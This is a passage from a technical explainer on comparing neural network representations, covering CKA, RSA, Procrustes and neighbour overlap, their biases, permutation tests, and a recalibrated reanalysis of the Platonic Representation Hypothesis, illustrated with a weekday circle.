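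Two unrelated models have an expected overlap of k/(N − 1), which reaches 1 when k includes every other input, so a score means little without k and N. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) notes that the measure also ignores exact distances and global geometry. This is a serious weakness for claims about shape. Suppose model A places the seven days of the week at equal steps around a circle, and model B places them at equal steps along a straight line from Monday to Sunday. With k = 2, only Monday and Sunday lose a shared neighbour (one each), so the overlap is 6/7, or 0.86, even though model B has no loop. Linear CKA for the same pair is 0.47.

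*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds distances back in by weighting each shared neighbour. The weight is 1 when the neighbour is equally far away in both models, relative to a typical distance in each, and shrinks as these relative distances diverge, which would lower the score. The method still compares only neighbours that both models share.

### Scores on the four-point example

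In model A's inner-product table, each point has an inner product of 1 with itself, −1 with the opposite point and 0 with its two neighbours. The squared entries add up to 8. The rotated copy has the same table, so its CKA with model A is 1.

For the ellipse that is twice as long as it is wide, the four entries that involve only the first and third points are four times as large. The ellipse's squared entries add up to 68, and their products with model A's matching entries add up to 20, so CKA is 20/√(8 × 68) = 0.857. In the swapped circle, the −1 entries are in different places from model A's, so only the four diagonal entries are nonzero in both matrices, and CKA is 4/8 = 0.5.

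| Model B's points | Linear CKA | RSA (ranks of Euclidean distances) | Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | Procrustes similarity | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ellipse, 2:1 | 0.857 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.949 | 1 |
| Ellipse, 10:1 | 0.714 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.774 | 1 |
| Flattened onto a line | 0.707 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.707 | 1 |
| Perfect circle, two points swapped | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

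Unlike CCA, CKA penalises the 2:1 stretch, and it does so more heavily than Procrustes does because it squares the singular values. But CKA hardly distinguishes a 10:1 ellipse (0.714) from a line (0.707), because the ellipse's short axis contributes almost nothing once its variance is squared. A researcher who sees a CKA of 0.71 therefore cannot tell whether the second model has a thin loop or no loop at all.

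RSA gives the ellipse 0 because its six distances rank differently from those in model A. In model A, the two diagonals are the longest distances. In the 2:1 ellipse, one diagonal is still the longest, but the other is shorter than the four sides. This happens whenever the ratio of the axes exceeds √3 (about 1.73). The score is 0.98 for any ratio between 1 and √3, and 0 for any larger ratio. With so few distances, a rank correlation changes in large jumps, so a researcher should also look at the distances. The neighbour overlap is also coarse here. Any two lists of two neighbours chosen from three other points share at least one, so the overlap cannot fall below 0.5, and unrelated arrangements average 0.67.

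The CKA of 0.5 for the swapped circle comes entirely from the diagonal of the table, which compares each input with itself and so contains no information about how different inputs relate. A Gaussian kernel can make this worse. The swapped circle scores 0.72 when σ equals the median distance, and 0.998 when σ is 0.4 of the median, one of the settings that worked well for whole layers. The narrow kernel makes nearly all entries off the diagonal close to 0, so both tables resemble the identity matrix.

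### Why few points in many dimensions look alike

High-dimensional activations can produce the same effect without a narrow kernel. Suppose each activation vector consists of P independent random numbers with variance 1. The squared distance between two vectors is then a sum of P independent terms, with mean 2P and a standard deviation that is a fraction √(2/P) of the mean. At a width of 4,096, the distances themselves vary by only about 1%. Twelve random vectors are therefore almost equally far apart, like the corners of a regular simplex. The same is true of twelve unrelated vectors from another model, so the two tables of distances are almost identical however the researcher pairs the rows.

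Murphy and colleagues quote an approximation for the CKA of two such unrelated clouds, with N inputs and widths P₁ and P₂:

CKA ≈ P₁P₂ / √((P₁² + (N + 1)P₁)(P₂² + (N + 1)P₂)).

For equal widths this simplifies to P/(P + N + 1), where P is the width and N is the number of inputs. At width 4,096, it gives 0.997 for the twelve months, 0.80 for 1,000 inputs, and still 0.04 for 100,000.

The simplified formula follows from the two kinds of entry in the table. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of a random vector, about P. The other entries average 0 but have a typical size of √P. When we multiply two unrelated tables entry by entry and add the products, the N diagonal products contribute about NP², and the rest cancel on average. When we square and add the entries of a single table, nothing cancels, so the off-diagonal entries add about N²P to the NP² from the diagonal. Dividing the first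 sum by the second gives P/(P + N), which is nearly the same as the formula.

Widening either model can thus raise the score. Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 coordinates with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 coordinates. By the formula, CKA should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range, even though the matrices are unrelated. As with regression, this can make the widest layer look like the best match.

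### Why real activations inflate less

Trained models do not spread their variance evenly over thousands of directions. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, express the bias of CKA in terms of the participation ratio. A short calculation gives an exact version for a fixed set of inputs. If we pair the rows of two centred data matrices at random, the CKA averaged over all pairings is

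√(γ_A γ_B) / (N − 1),

where γ_A and γ_B are the participation ratios of the two clouds. The width does not appear in it. The largest possible value of γ is N − 1, which occurs when all the points are equidistant, and the chance score is then 1. If both models place seven weekdays on a regular circle, γ is 2 and the chance score is 0.33. For twelve months it is 0.18.

The 150 averages of the counting curve vary mostly in six dimensions, and their γ is below 7. Comparing them with an unrelated curve of similar dimension would give a chance score below 0.05. For whole layers compared on 1,000 inputs, with a participation ratio of 20 in each model, the chance score is 0.02, rather than the 0.80 that the Gaussian formula gives at width 4,096. The risk of a high chance score is greatest for small sets of averages. If noise or unrelated differences spread the weekday averages over all six available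 dimensions, the chance score rises from 0.33 towards 1.

Murphy and colleagues compared image classifiers with scans of human brain responses to 720 images, then shuffled the brain data so that responses no longer matched the images. CKA was only slightly lower for the shuffled data than for the original, and in another type of recording it was the same. They suggest that CKA detects a general structure typical of brain data. The formula offers a simpler explanation. Shuffling the rows does not change the participation ratio, so the chance score stays the same. The formula also predicts their finding that purely random data scored even higher, since random data has a larger participation ratio.

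### Removing the bias

The diagonal causes the problem, so the correction begins by removing it. Let K̃ and L̃ be the two tables of inner products with their diagonals set to 0, let kᵢ and lᵢ be their row sums, and let k and l be the sums of all their entries. Instead of Σ K_ij L_ij, the debiased version uses an estimator that Le Song and colleagues derived:

S(K, L) = [Σ K̃_ij L̃_ij + kl / ((N − 1)(N − 2)) − (2 / (N − 2)) Σ kᵢlᵢ] / (N(N − 3)).

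The first term compares the relations between different inputs. The other two do the centring, and their coefficients ensure that no input is compared with itself. Debiased CKA is S(K, L)/√(S(K, K) S(L, L)). It averages close to 0 for unrelated point clouds and can be negative. In tests by Murphy and colleagues, it stayed near 0 for random matrices of every width and for shuffled brain data, but was positive for some brain regions when the images matched.

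The correction assumes that the inputs are a random sample from a larger population, and it needs at least four inputs. With very few, it removes real information along with the bias. In the four-point example, the swapped circle gets a debiased score of −0.5, which correctly signals a mismatch, but every ellipse and even the circle flattened onto a line score exactly 1. This happens because a corrected table for N inputs has only N(N − 3)/2 independent numbers, which is two for N = 4, and neither captures this stretch. With seven equally spaced weekdays, a 2:1 ellipse scores 0.84 against the circle, close to its ordinary CKA of 0.857. If the days are equidistant in both models, the correction leaves nothing to compare, and the formula becomes 0/0.

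Some bias remains even with many inputs, because a ratio of unbiased estimates such as S(K, L) is itself biased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no estimator of CKA can be completely unbiased, but they give an unbiased estimator for the squared distance between the two centred tables. Their bound on its error shrinks as the researcher samples more inputs and coordinates, at a rate that does not depend on how many dimensions the inputs vary in. Unlike CKA, this distance depends on the overall size of the activations, so a researcher would first have to decide how to scale each model's activations.

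Chun and colleagues found another bias, in the opposite direction. Neuroscientists usually record only some of the neurons in a brain region, which makes debiased CKA too low. If the region's activity has a participation ratio of γ and the researcher samples Q neurons from each of two identical populations, the score is about 1/(1 + (γ − 1)/Q) instead of 1. With γ and Q both equal to 50, this is 0.51. Researchers can read every coordinate of a language model's representations, so the problem arises only if they keep a random subset to save computation.

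### Agreement at large and small distances

A single score for thousands of inputs can hide large differences between scales. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) examined 16 publicly available models, from BERT and GPT-2 to versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with up to 7 billion parameters. They took 10,000 sentences from each of two collections of web text, averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens at the next-to-last layer, and computed tables of correlation distance.

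To compare scales, they introduced neighbourhood-weighted RSA, which ranks all the distances once, as ordinary RSA does, but computes the correlation only over pairs of nearby sentences. A pair counts as nearby if either sentence is among the other's k nearest neighbours in either model. When k is large enough to include all the other sentences, the score equals the ordinary RSA score.

Ordinary RSA, averaged over pairs of models, was about 0.53. The score was near 0.10 with the smallest neighbourhoods, 50 sentences out of 10,000, and rose to about 0.31 with neighbourhoods of 2,000. Wu and Khosla conclude that the broad layout of sentences is similar across models, but the arrangement of close neighbours is much less so.

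Two artificial examples show that the score need not rise with neighbourhood size. Each has 20 points in five groups. In the first, the two models arrange the points within each group identically but put the groups in different places, so the local score is 1.00 and the global score is 0.14. In the second, the groups are in the same places but the points within each group are shuffled, so the local score is −0.16 and the global score is 0.93.

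These examples show that the two scores can differ in either direction, but not what local score to expect if two models agree equally well at every scale. Part of the drop to 0.10 probably comes from how the method selects pairs. Correlations usually shrink when the data cover only a narrow range of values. The method also includes pairs that are close in only one model, which lowers the correlation further. For two normally distributed measurements with a correlation of 0.53, keeping every case in the lowest 1% on either measurement leaves a negative correlation. A local score of 0.10 is therefore weaker evidence of local disagreement than the comparison with 0.53 suggests. Comparing it with the local scores of simulated models that have the same amount of noise at all distances would show how much of the gap comes from pair selection.

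The second artificial example matters most for shapes such as the weekday circle. Sentences that differ only in the day of the week lie closer together than sentences on different topics. Two models could put this cluster in the same place among all other sentences and still arrange the days differently within it. The seven days contribute only 21 of the roughly 50 million distances among 10,000 sentences, so scrambling the days would not visibly change the global score. A low global score does not rule out a shared circle either, as the first example shows.

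Models can agree fairly well about a group of sentences that a researcher defines by meaning, even though they agree less about each sentence's nearest neighbours in web text. Wu and Khosla also generated groups of 50 sentences that share a linguistic property and computed ordinary RSA within each group. RSA averaged 0.44 where the sentences expressed the same relation but named different entities, compared with 0.48 across a varied set of sentences. The same-relation groups are the closest case to weekday templates, so the weak agreement among neighbours in web text does not mean that models must disagree about the weekdays.

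To test a shape, a researcher has to compute the table from the shape's own points, so the problems of small samples return. For the seven days of the week, RSA correlates 21 distances. If these were independent, chance alone would give scores with a standard deviation of 0.22, so an RSA of 0.4 would be less than two standard deviations above zero.

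## How the choice of points and subspace decides what is compared

Whole-layer scores mostly reflect the directions of largest variance, so they give little information about the weekday circle, which occupies only two of the layer's hundreds or thousands of directions.

### A circle with 1% of the variance

Suppose a circle accounts for 1% of the variance in model A. Model B shares the other 99%, but its remaining 1% is something unrelated instead of a circle. A rotation that matches the shared part contributes 0.99 to the Procrustes similarity, and it can be chosen so that the remaining 1% doesn't lower the total. The score is therefore at least 0.99.

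Now suppose that both models contain the same circle, again with 1% of the variance, and that everything else in each model is uncorrelated across inputs with everything in the other. Only the circle contributes to XᵀY, so the singular values of XᵀY add up to 0.01. In practice, the researcher could not distinguish this score from chance, since two unrelated networks of width 768 can score about 0.24 on 10,000 inputs.

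The table gives other scores for the same two cases, assuming the remaining 99% is spread evenly over 50 directions. Linear CKA squares the variances, so the circle counts for even less. The mean canonical correlation counts all 52 directions equally, which raises the circle's weight only a little.

| Score | Circle missing from B, rest shared | Circle shared, rest unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes similarity | 0.99 | 0.01 |
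| Linear CKA | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Procrustes, last two directions only | 0 | 1 |

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured this insensitivity in BERT, an older language model of width 768. They deleted principal components from the last layer, starting with the smallest, and measured its distance from the original layer. They compared this distance with the average distance between copies of BERT trained from different seeds. They also trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to tell positive from negative film reviews. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletions.

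CKA showed a larger difference than a change of seed only after 97% of the components had been deleted, leaving about 23. By then the classifier's accuracy had fallen to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The Procrustes distance passed that threshold with about 85% of components deleted and accuracy at 70%, and projection-weighted CCA with about 55% deleted and accuracy at 75%. A circle could therefore be deleted along with hundreds of other directions before any of these scores changed more than they would with a new seed.

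The greater sensitivity of projection-weighted CCA has a drawback. In the same paper, the measure put layer 7 of one copy of BERT further from layer 7 of another copy than from any other layer in its own network. Procrustes could at least separate layers four or five apart. As *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) points out, CKA, like any global statistic, does not identify which features two models share. Even a perfectly calibrated score would therefore not show whether both models have the circle.

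### Outliers among inputs and coordinates

A single unusual input can have more influence than a whole shape. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to linear CKA when some points in a copy of a cloud move far away. If only one of N points moves, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

(1 / (N − 1)) × (‖x‖² / average squared length) × √γ,

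where x is the point's original centred activation and γ is the participation ratio. For 10,000 inputs, a point of average length and a γ of 20, the limit is 0.0004, although the other 9,999 points are in the same places in both clouds.

They also tried this on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Moving a subset of the activations in a direction that kept the classes separable brought CKA between the original and shifted activations close to 0, yet one linear classifier was still over 90% accurate on both. A single image's activations had to be moved much farther to have the same effect. The researchers added these shifts by hand and accept that such shifts may never occur in many applications.

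An outlier that both models share has the opposite effect. If the same input lies far from all the others in both models, it dominates both tables of inner products, and CKA approaches 1 however the other inputs are arranged. This is a practical concern for language models, where some tokens acquire extremely large activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the activation of such a token then keeps nearly the same direction in later layers and for different inputs. Including these tokens from both models adds a group of distant points that the models share.

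Individual coordinates can also dominate cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined four language models of width 768 and found that one to five coordinates largely determined the cosine similarity between tokens in later layers. In two layers of XLNet, one coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average cosine similarity. When they removed three coordinates from GPT-2's last layer, the similarities computed from the other 765 explained only 23% of the variance in the original ones. When they set coordinates to zero one at a time, the ones that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that changed the model's predictions most.

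More recent models have similar outliers. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *LastOPD*, compared Alibaba's open models Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B. The models' middle layers had a CKA of 0.99, although the models scored 24.5 and 82.9 on a test of 500 mathematics problems. Nearly every pairing of middle layers scored about as high, so CKA did little to show which layers corresponded. Yang and colleagues attribute the high scores to a few coordinates. In the five models they surveyed, the largest coordinate had an average magnitude 32 to 83 times the median.

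To show how much these coordinates matter, Yang and colleagues removed the top 1% from each model (20 of 2,048 in one and 25 of 2,560 in the other). The cosine similarity between the models' activations, measured after a fitted projection between the two widths, fell from 0.88 to 0.29.

Outliers do not dominate every comparison. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest coordinate accounted for about 9% of the variance on average (1% to 17% across models), and the top five together accounted for about 19%. But even a coordinate with 9% of the variance affects the comparison far more than a circle with 1%.

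Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This works for their purpose, comparing words within a model, but it is risky for comparing shapes. Dividing the coordinates by different numbers can stretch a circle into an ellipse, and because each model has its own coordinates, it can stretch the same circle differently in each. Leaving out the outlier coordinates is safer, provided the researcher first checks that the shape hardly varies along them.

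### Choosing the inputs

How much of the variance a shape accounts for depends on the inputs. For example, the representations of the weekdays may form a circle. If one token in a thousand of web text names a weekday, and the circle accounts for 10% of the variance at those tokens, it accounts for about 0.01% of the total variance. If the inputs are matched templates and the points are seven averages, one for each weekday, the same circle might account for most of the variance.

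The choice of inputs can also change how similar two models appear overall. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compared text models on groups of 500 English words, ordered from common to rare, and the models agreed more about the common words. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that whether models similar on one dataset are also similar on another depends mainly on their training objectives, and less on their architecture and size. A similarity score from one collection of text may therefore not hold for another, and it is a poor guide to the score on just the seven weekday names.

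### Isolating the shape's subspace

A researcher can project each model's activations onto a small subspace that contains the shape, so that variation in the rest of the layer doesn't obscure it. The comparison then depends on how the researcher found that subspace in each model.

Keeping the top principal components of all activations is simple, but it selects the directions with the most variance, regardless of what produces it. Suppose the circle's two directions rank 45th and 46th in model A but 55th and 56th in model B. A researcher who keeps 50 components from each will find the circle in A and wrongly conclude that B has none.

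Principal components of the concept averages are a better choice, because only differences among the days affect them. But the days differ in more than their cyclic order, for example in how often each name occurs in text or whether the day falls on a weekend. If one of these differences accounts for more variance than the circle in only one model, the top two components will show the circle in one model and something else in the other.

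These components can also produce a lookalike. When points change gradually along a sequence with no loop, principal component analysis tends to bend the sequence into a horseshoe. For seven days numbered k = 0 to 6, a typical horseshoe has the coordinates

(cos(π(k + ½)/7), cos(2π(k + ½)/7)).

The days are in calendar order around the centre, and their Procrustes similarity to a regular heptagon is 0.94. But Sunday and Monday are 1.95 apart, while other neighbouring days are between 0.57 and 0.91 apart, so the week forms a horseshoe instead of a closed loop. A researcher who claims to have found a circle should report the distance between Sunday and Monday as well as the overall fit.

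A researcher can also train a probe, a linear readout that predicts a label from an activation, and use its weight vectors to define the subspace. A probe can find a shape with little variance, but the directions that predict the label may not be the ones in which the days differ most, so the subspace may contain only a small part of the circle. If the label is weekday or weekend, the probe gives a single direction, and projecting onto it flattens any circle. A probe can instead be trained to predict positions on a circle, but like any flexible map, it can then produce a circle from almost any seven points, so the researcher has to test it on held-out days.

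Some researchers plot pairs of components and choose the plane in which the shape looks clearest. Ten components form 45 pairs, and searching through them raises the chance of finding one that resembles the expected shape by chance. This method can also miss a real circle, because the circle may not lie in the plane of any two components. A circle tilted by 60° to the plotted plane looks like an ellipse twice as long as it is wide.

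Removing a known source of variance before making any of these choices can help. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) looks for subspaces that correspond to different kinds of behaviour in a model. All of these subspaces shared a large component related to the model's decision, such as whether to refuse a request, which made them look more alike than they were. The paper therefore removes the two components most related to the decision before measuring overlap. For weekdays, a researcher might remove the direction that follows the hour of the day, but only after checking that the weekday circle does not vary along it.

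With any method, researchers can easily check how much of the shape the subspace keeps by projecting the centred weekday averages onto it and reporting the fraction of their variance that remains in each model. If the subspace keeps 90% in model A and 15% in model B, a poor match is weak evidence about whether B has the circle.

### Principal angles

Principal angles seem a natural way to compare two models' planes. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The next is the smallest such angle between directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. If the columns of B₁ and B₂ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of B₁ᵀB₂ are the cosines of these angles. Two planes coincide when both angles are 0°.

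The calculation requires both bases to lie in the same space, so B₁ᵀB₂ is not defined for models of different widths. Equal widths make the calculation possible, but they don't by themselves make the result meaningful. If two seeds of a 768-dimensional model store the same circle in randomly rotated coordinates, the principal angles between their planes will typically exceed 85° only because the coordinates differ.

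To compare representations across networks, researchers usually either fit a map between them, such as a Procrustes rotation, or use a measure that does not depend on orientation, such as CKA (*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, 2026). *Skin-Deep* (2026) uses principal angles to compare directions within one model and linear CKA to compare models, which may have different widths.

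If the researcher fits a rotation to the two circles, it maps one plane onto the other, and both principal angles become 0° by construction. The angles are informative only if the researcher fits the rotation to other inputs. Even then, they don't measure where the days lie within each plane, so a circle with the days in calendar order and one with the days scrambled could have principal angles of 0°.

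Canonical correlations are also cosines of principal angles, but between different subspaces, those spanned by the columns of X and Y. Each column has one entry per input, and both models receive the same inputs, so the columns already lie in a common space and the correlations can be calculated without a map.

### What centring removes

Weekday activations often share a large component that can hide the circle when they are compared by cosine similarity. Suppose that the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 whose centre is 10 units from the origin, in a direction at right angles to the circle's plane. The cosine similarity is 0.996 between neighbouring days and 0.981 between days three steps apart, so all seven look almost identical. Subtracting the mean does not change the circle, but it makes the circle visible in the similarities, which become 0.62 for neighbours, −0.22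 for days two steps apart and −0.90 for days three steps apart.

A large mean can also make two models look alike. If model B places the scrambled week around a centre that is also 10 units from the origin, the Procrustes similarity is 100/101, or 0.99, without centring and 0 with it. The uncentred similarity is high because the mean accounts for 99% of the average squared length and the circle, as in the earlier example, for only 1%.

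Skipping the centring step does not always raise an alignment score. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, centring and rescaling the activations increased the measured alignment for every pair of models. The paper suggests that subtracting the mean removes a dominant component specific to each model, although smaller ones may remain.

The choice of mean to subtract also matters. Subtracting the average activation over general web text leaves in whatever weekday sentences have in common, which may be much larger than the circle of days. To study how the days are arranged, the researcher should subtract the mean of the seven days. If some days have more prompts than others, averaging within each day first keeps the mean from shifting towards the days with the most prompts.

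### Which points to fit the map on

Suppose a researcher fits a rotation to the seven weekday averages and measures how well the same seven points match. A good match, if clearly better than chance, means that the two sets of points have nearly the same shape. A poor match means that the days differ in order or proportions, or that one model's averages contain other variation. Both models may still arrange the days in a circle. An affine map fits almost any seven points perfectly, so the researcher has to leave days out of the fit and test the map on them. If the map fails to predict an omitted day, this may mean only that the other six do not determine it.

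Because this map is fitted only to the weekdays, it cannot show whether the two circles have the same relation to the rest of each model. To test that, the researcher can fit the map to a broad set of other inputs, called anchors, and apply it to the weekdays without refitting. Success supports the much stronger claim that a map learned from unrelated words also carries Monday to Monday and Tuesday to Tuesday.

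A low held-out Procrustes score is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the circle is absent or that it is present but oriented differently relative to the anchors. Suppose that both models have a perfect circle, and the map sends the plane of one circle onto the plane of the other but leaves the days rotated by an angle φ within that plane. The held-out score is then cos φ, so a quarter turn gives 0 and a half turn gives −1, although a rotation fitted to the days themselves would give 1. The score is also 0 if the map sends the circle into a plane at right angles to that of model B's circle.

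The anchors may also cause the misfit. If they do not vary in the circle's plane, they do not determine the rotation there, so that part of the fitted map is arbitrary. The researcher can check this by measuring the anchors' variance in that plane. The distance between the circles' centres can also add to the misfit. After applying the map, the researcher can subtract each model's weekday mean to separate this distance from differences in how the days are arranged.

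Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, used anchors to study whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English. They trained 40 language models of 310 million parameters each, some on English alone and others on English and one of eight other languages. All had the same architecture, tokenizer and training recipe. In separate comparisons, they matched either the amount of English or the total amount of training, and used either the same English documents or different ones.

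For each pair of models, the researchers used 3,000 common English words to fit a separate orthogonal map at each layer. They then measured where 1,000 other English concepts, such as "wedding dress", fell on 50 contrasts, such as white versus red. A contrast is a unit vector u pointing from one word's activation towards the other's, and a concept's position on it is the inner product x·u, where x is the concept's activation. The researchers averaged the absolute difference between the two models' positions.

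English-only models that differed only in their seeds also differed from one another, by an average of 2.26 after the shorter training run and 3.20 after the longer one. Bilingual models differed from English-only models by a further 0.386 on average, or about 14% more, when they shared English documents. Without the comparison between seeds, a researcher might have attributed the whole difference to the second language.

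But the map seems to have had no effect on this result. If W is the orthogonal map and the researchers applied it to both the concept x and the contrast u, the position afterwards is

(xW)·(uW) = xWWᵀuᵀ = x·u,

which is the same as before. The reported numbers fit this explanation. The excess was 0.386, with a standard deviation of 0.248, whether they fitted the map to the models' input embeddings or to their contextual activations. The held-out disagreement also stayed the same to the precision reported when they varied the number of anchors from 500 to 3,000. Mukherjee and colleagues present this as evidence that the result is robust, but no orthogonal map could have changed it. An affine map does change lengths and angles, and with one the excess was 0.580.

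The finding is still evidence that bilingual training changes distances and angles among English concepts within a model, but it doesn't show whether a map fitted to common words works for other concepts. A direct test would project the mapped concept xW onto the second model's own contrast direction, or measure the distance from xW to the second model's activation for the same concept. The evidence is also limited because there was only one seed for each bilingual condition and three distinct pairs of English-only seeds. A control set of 100 physical words, such as body parts, showed an excess of 0.483, so the change is not specific to cultural concepts.

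The calculation in *Double Trouble* in effect measures each model separately and compares the results. For weekdays, a researcher could record the angles between neighbouring days, the ratio of the variances along the circle's two axes, and the distance between Sunday and Monday. No map between the models is involved, so a difference in these numbers cannot come from a bad fit. It could still come from noise, the prompts, or a subspace that kept more of the shape in one model than in the other.

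Agreement between two representations shows only that they match on the properties measured. For example, a circle with the days of the week in scrambled order is as round as one with the days in calendar order. A test of roundness would therefore not distinguish them, but comparing the distances between labelled days would.

Using more than one of these designs can narrow down the cause of a failure. Suppose the labelled distances agree and a rotation fitted to the weekdays matches them closely, but a map fitted to anchors puts the weekdays in the wrong places. Both models then arrange the days in the same way. If the anchors vary enough in the circle's plane and the map works on other held-out words, the circle is probably oriented differently relative to other concepts in the two models.

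## How chance and searching produce false replications

Two models can score well on any of these comparisons without sharing the shape being tested for, and a researcher who tries enough layers will eventually find two that agree. Interpreting a score therefore requires a null distribution, the set of scores the same method gives when the two models have no relationship of the kind tested.

### The permutation test

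The usual way to obtain a null distribution is to break the correspondence between the rows and leave everything else unchanged:

1. Run the whole analysis with the correct pairing and record the score.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, which might pair Monday in model A with Thursday in model B.
3. Run the whole analysis again on the shuffled data, including any choice of components and the fitting of the map.
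4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times with new shuffles.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by K + 1.

The result is the p-value. If the models are unrelated, the real pairing is just another random pairing, so the p-value is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

The most common mistake in a shuffle test is to keep the original rotation instead of refitting it after each shuffle. For example, a rotation fitted to two sets of seven random vectors in 768 dimensions gives a Procrustes similarity above 0.99. If the researcher keeps that rotation and only shuffles the rows, the shuffled scores average about 0, so the match looks far better than chance. If the researcher refits the rotation after each shuffle, the shuffled scores are also above 0.99.

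Probes cause the same problem, because a flexible probe can map any seven points onto a circle in calendar order. If the researcher trains a probe on each model and then shuffles the day labels, few shuffles match as well as the real pairing. Shuffling the labels before training instead produces two perfect circles every time, so the p-value is 1.

### How small the p-value can be

For a small set of inputs, the researcher can try every pairing instead of a random sample. Seven weekdays have 7! = 5,040 pairings. If both models place the days at the corners of a regular heptagon, moving every day along by one step or reversing the direction of the week matches as perfectly as the correct pairing, because a rotation or reflection can undo the change. A regular polygon with m corners matches itself under 2m relabellings, so the p-value cannot fall below 2m/m!.

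| Concept | Points | Pairings | Perfect pairings | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasons | 4 | 24 | 8 | 1/3 |
| Regular pentagon | 5 | 120 | 10 | 1/12 |
| Regular hexagon | 6 | 720 | 12 | 1/60 |
| Weekdays | 7 | 5,040 | 14 | 1/360 |
| Months | 12 | 479,001,600 | 24 | about 5 in 100 million |

A shuffle test on four seasons can never reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, however well the two models agree. With K random shuffles, the p-value also cannot be less than 1/(K + 1), so a test of the months with 500 shuffles cannot give a p-value below about 0.002.

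A p-value of 1/360 for the weekdays is evidence that both models have the days in the same cyclic order, up to direction. It does not rule out the coding error described earlier, which shifts every day by one. If the gaps between days are uneven in the same way in both models, the correct pairing scores higher than its 13 rotations and reflections, and the p-value can fall to 1/5,040.

The p-value can be low even when the order of the days is slightly wrong. Of the 5,040 ways to pair the corners of two regular heptagons, 14 have a Procrustes similarity of 1. Another 98 swap one pair of neighbouring days and have a similarity of 0.89, and 196 swap two separate pairs and have a similarity of 0.78. If a model has Tuesday and Wednesday the wrong way round, its p-value is 112/5,040, or 0.022, because 112 pairings have a similarity of at least 0.89. The scrambled week has a similarity of 0 and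 a p-value of 1. The p-value is also 1 if the days are equidistant in both models, because every pairing then fits perfectly.

Collecting more prompts does not lower the limit. With 100 prompts per day, a researcher could shuffle all 700 rows separately, but this would break up the groups of prompts about the same day. Two models could then match better than the shuffled pairings merely because each model separates the days. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* points out that shuffles of grouped data need to keep the groups intact. Here, all the prompts about a day must move together, which leaves the same 5,040 pairings.

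### Larger models look more alike by chance

In the same paper, Gröger, Wen and Brbić use shuffling to correct two effects that raise the similarity scores of larger models. One comes from width. They generated pairs of unrelated random matrices with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 coordinates. CKA rose with the ratio of coordinates to inputs, as the earlier formula predicts, and Procrustes scores were inflated too. RSA stayed near 0, and neighbour overlap changed little.

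Width also inflates CKA when the models share some structure. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA of two partly related sets of random vectors approaches 1 as the vectors get wider, whatever its true value. Among real image models that differed mainly in width, the score needed to beat chance on 1,024 images rose with the two models' combined width (correlation 0.88).

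Their correction rescales the score. Let τ be the 95th percentile of the real and shuffled scores together. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or 0 if this is negative. A perfect match still scores 1, and anything typical of shuffled data scores 0. For two regular heptagons τ is 0.78, so a week with one pair of neighbouring days swapped drops from 0.89 to 0.50.

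The other effect comes from depth, because researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average for the smaller models and 3.2 for the larger ones. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, which reduces the inflation, but deeper models still have more opportunities to get a high score by chance.

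To correct for choosing the highest-scoring layer pair, the researcher has to repeat that choice in the null distribution. Each shuffle applies one reordering of the inputs to all of model B's layers, which preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers. The researcher then recomputes the score for every layer pair, keeps the highest, and compares the real highest score with those from the shuffles.

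Gröger and colleagues tested this on artificial models with 2 to 128 layers of pure noise. The highest raw CKA rose with the number of layers. It still rose when they calibrated each layer pair separately before taking the highest score, but not when they repeated the selection of the highest score in every shuffle. They recommend at least 200 shuffles. This takes little compute for most measures, since reordering the inputs only rearranges a table that the researcher has already computed.

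### Reanalysing the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main evidence was that, among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more similar to one another, and that, as mentioned earlier, better language models share more nearest neighbours with vision models.

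Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of vision and language models with 1,024 image–caption pairs. They tested 204 model pairs, using language models from three families and vision models from five, and took the highest score over all layers for each pair. They correlated these scores with the language models' capability ranking, before and after calibration.

| Measure | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
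|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
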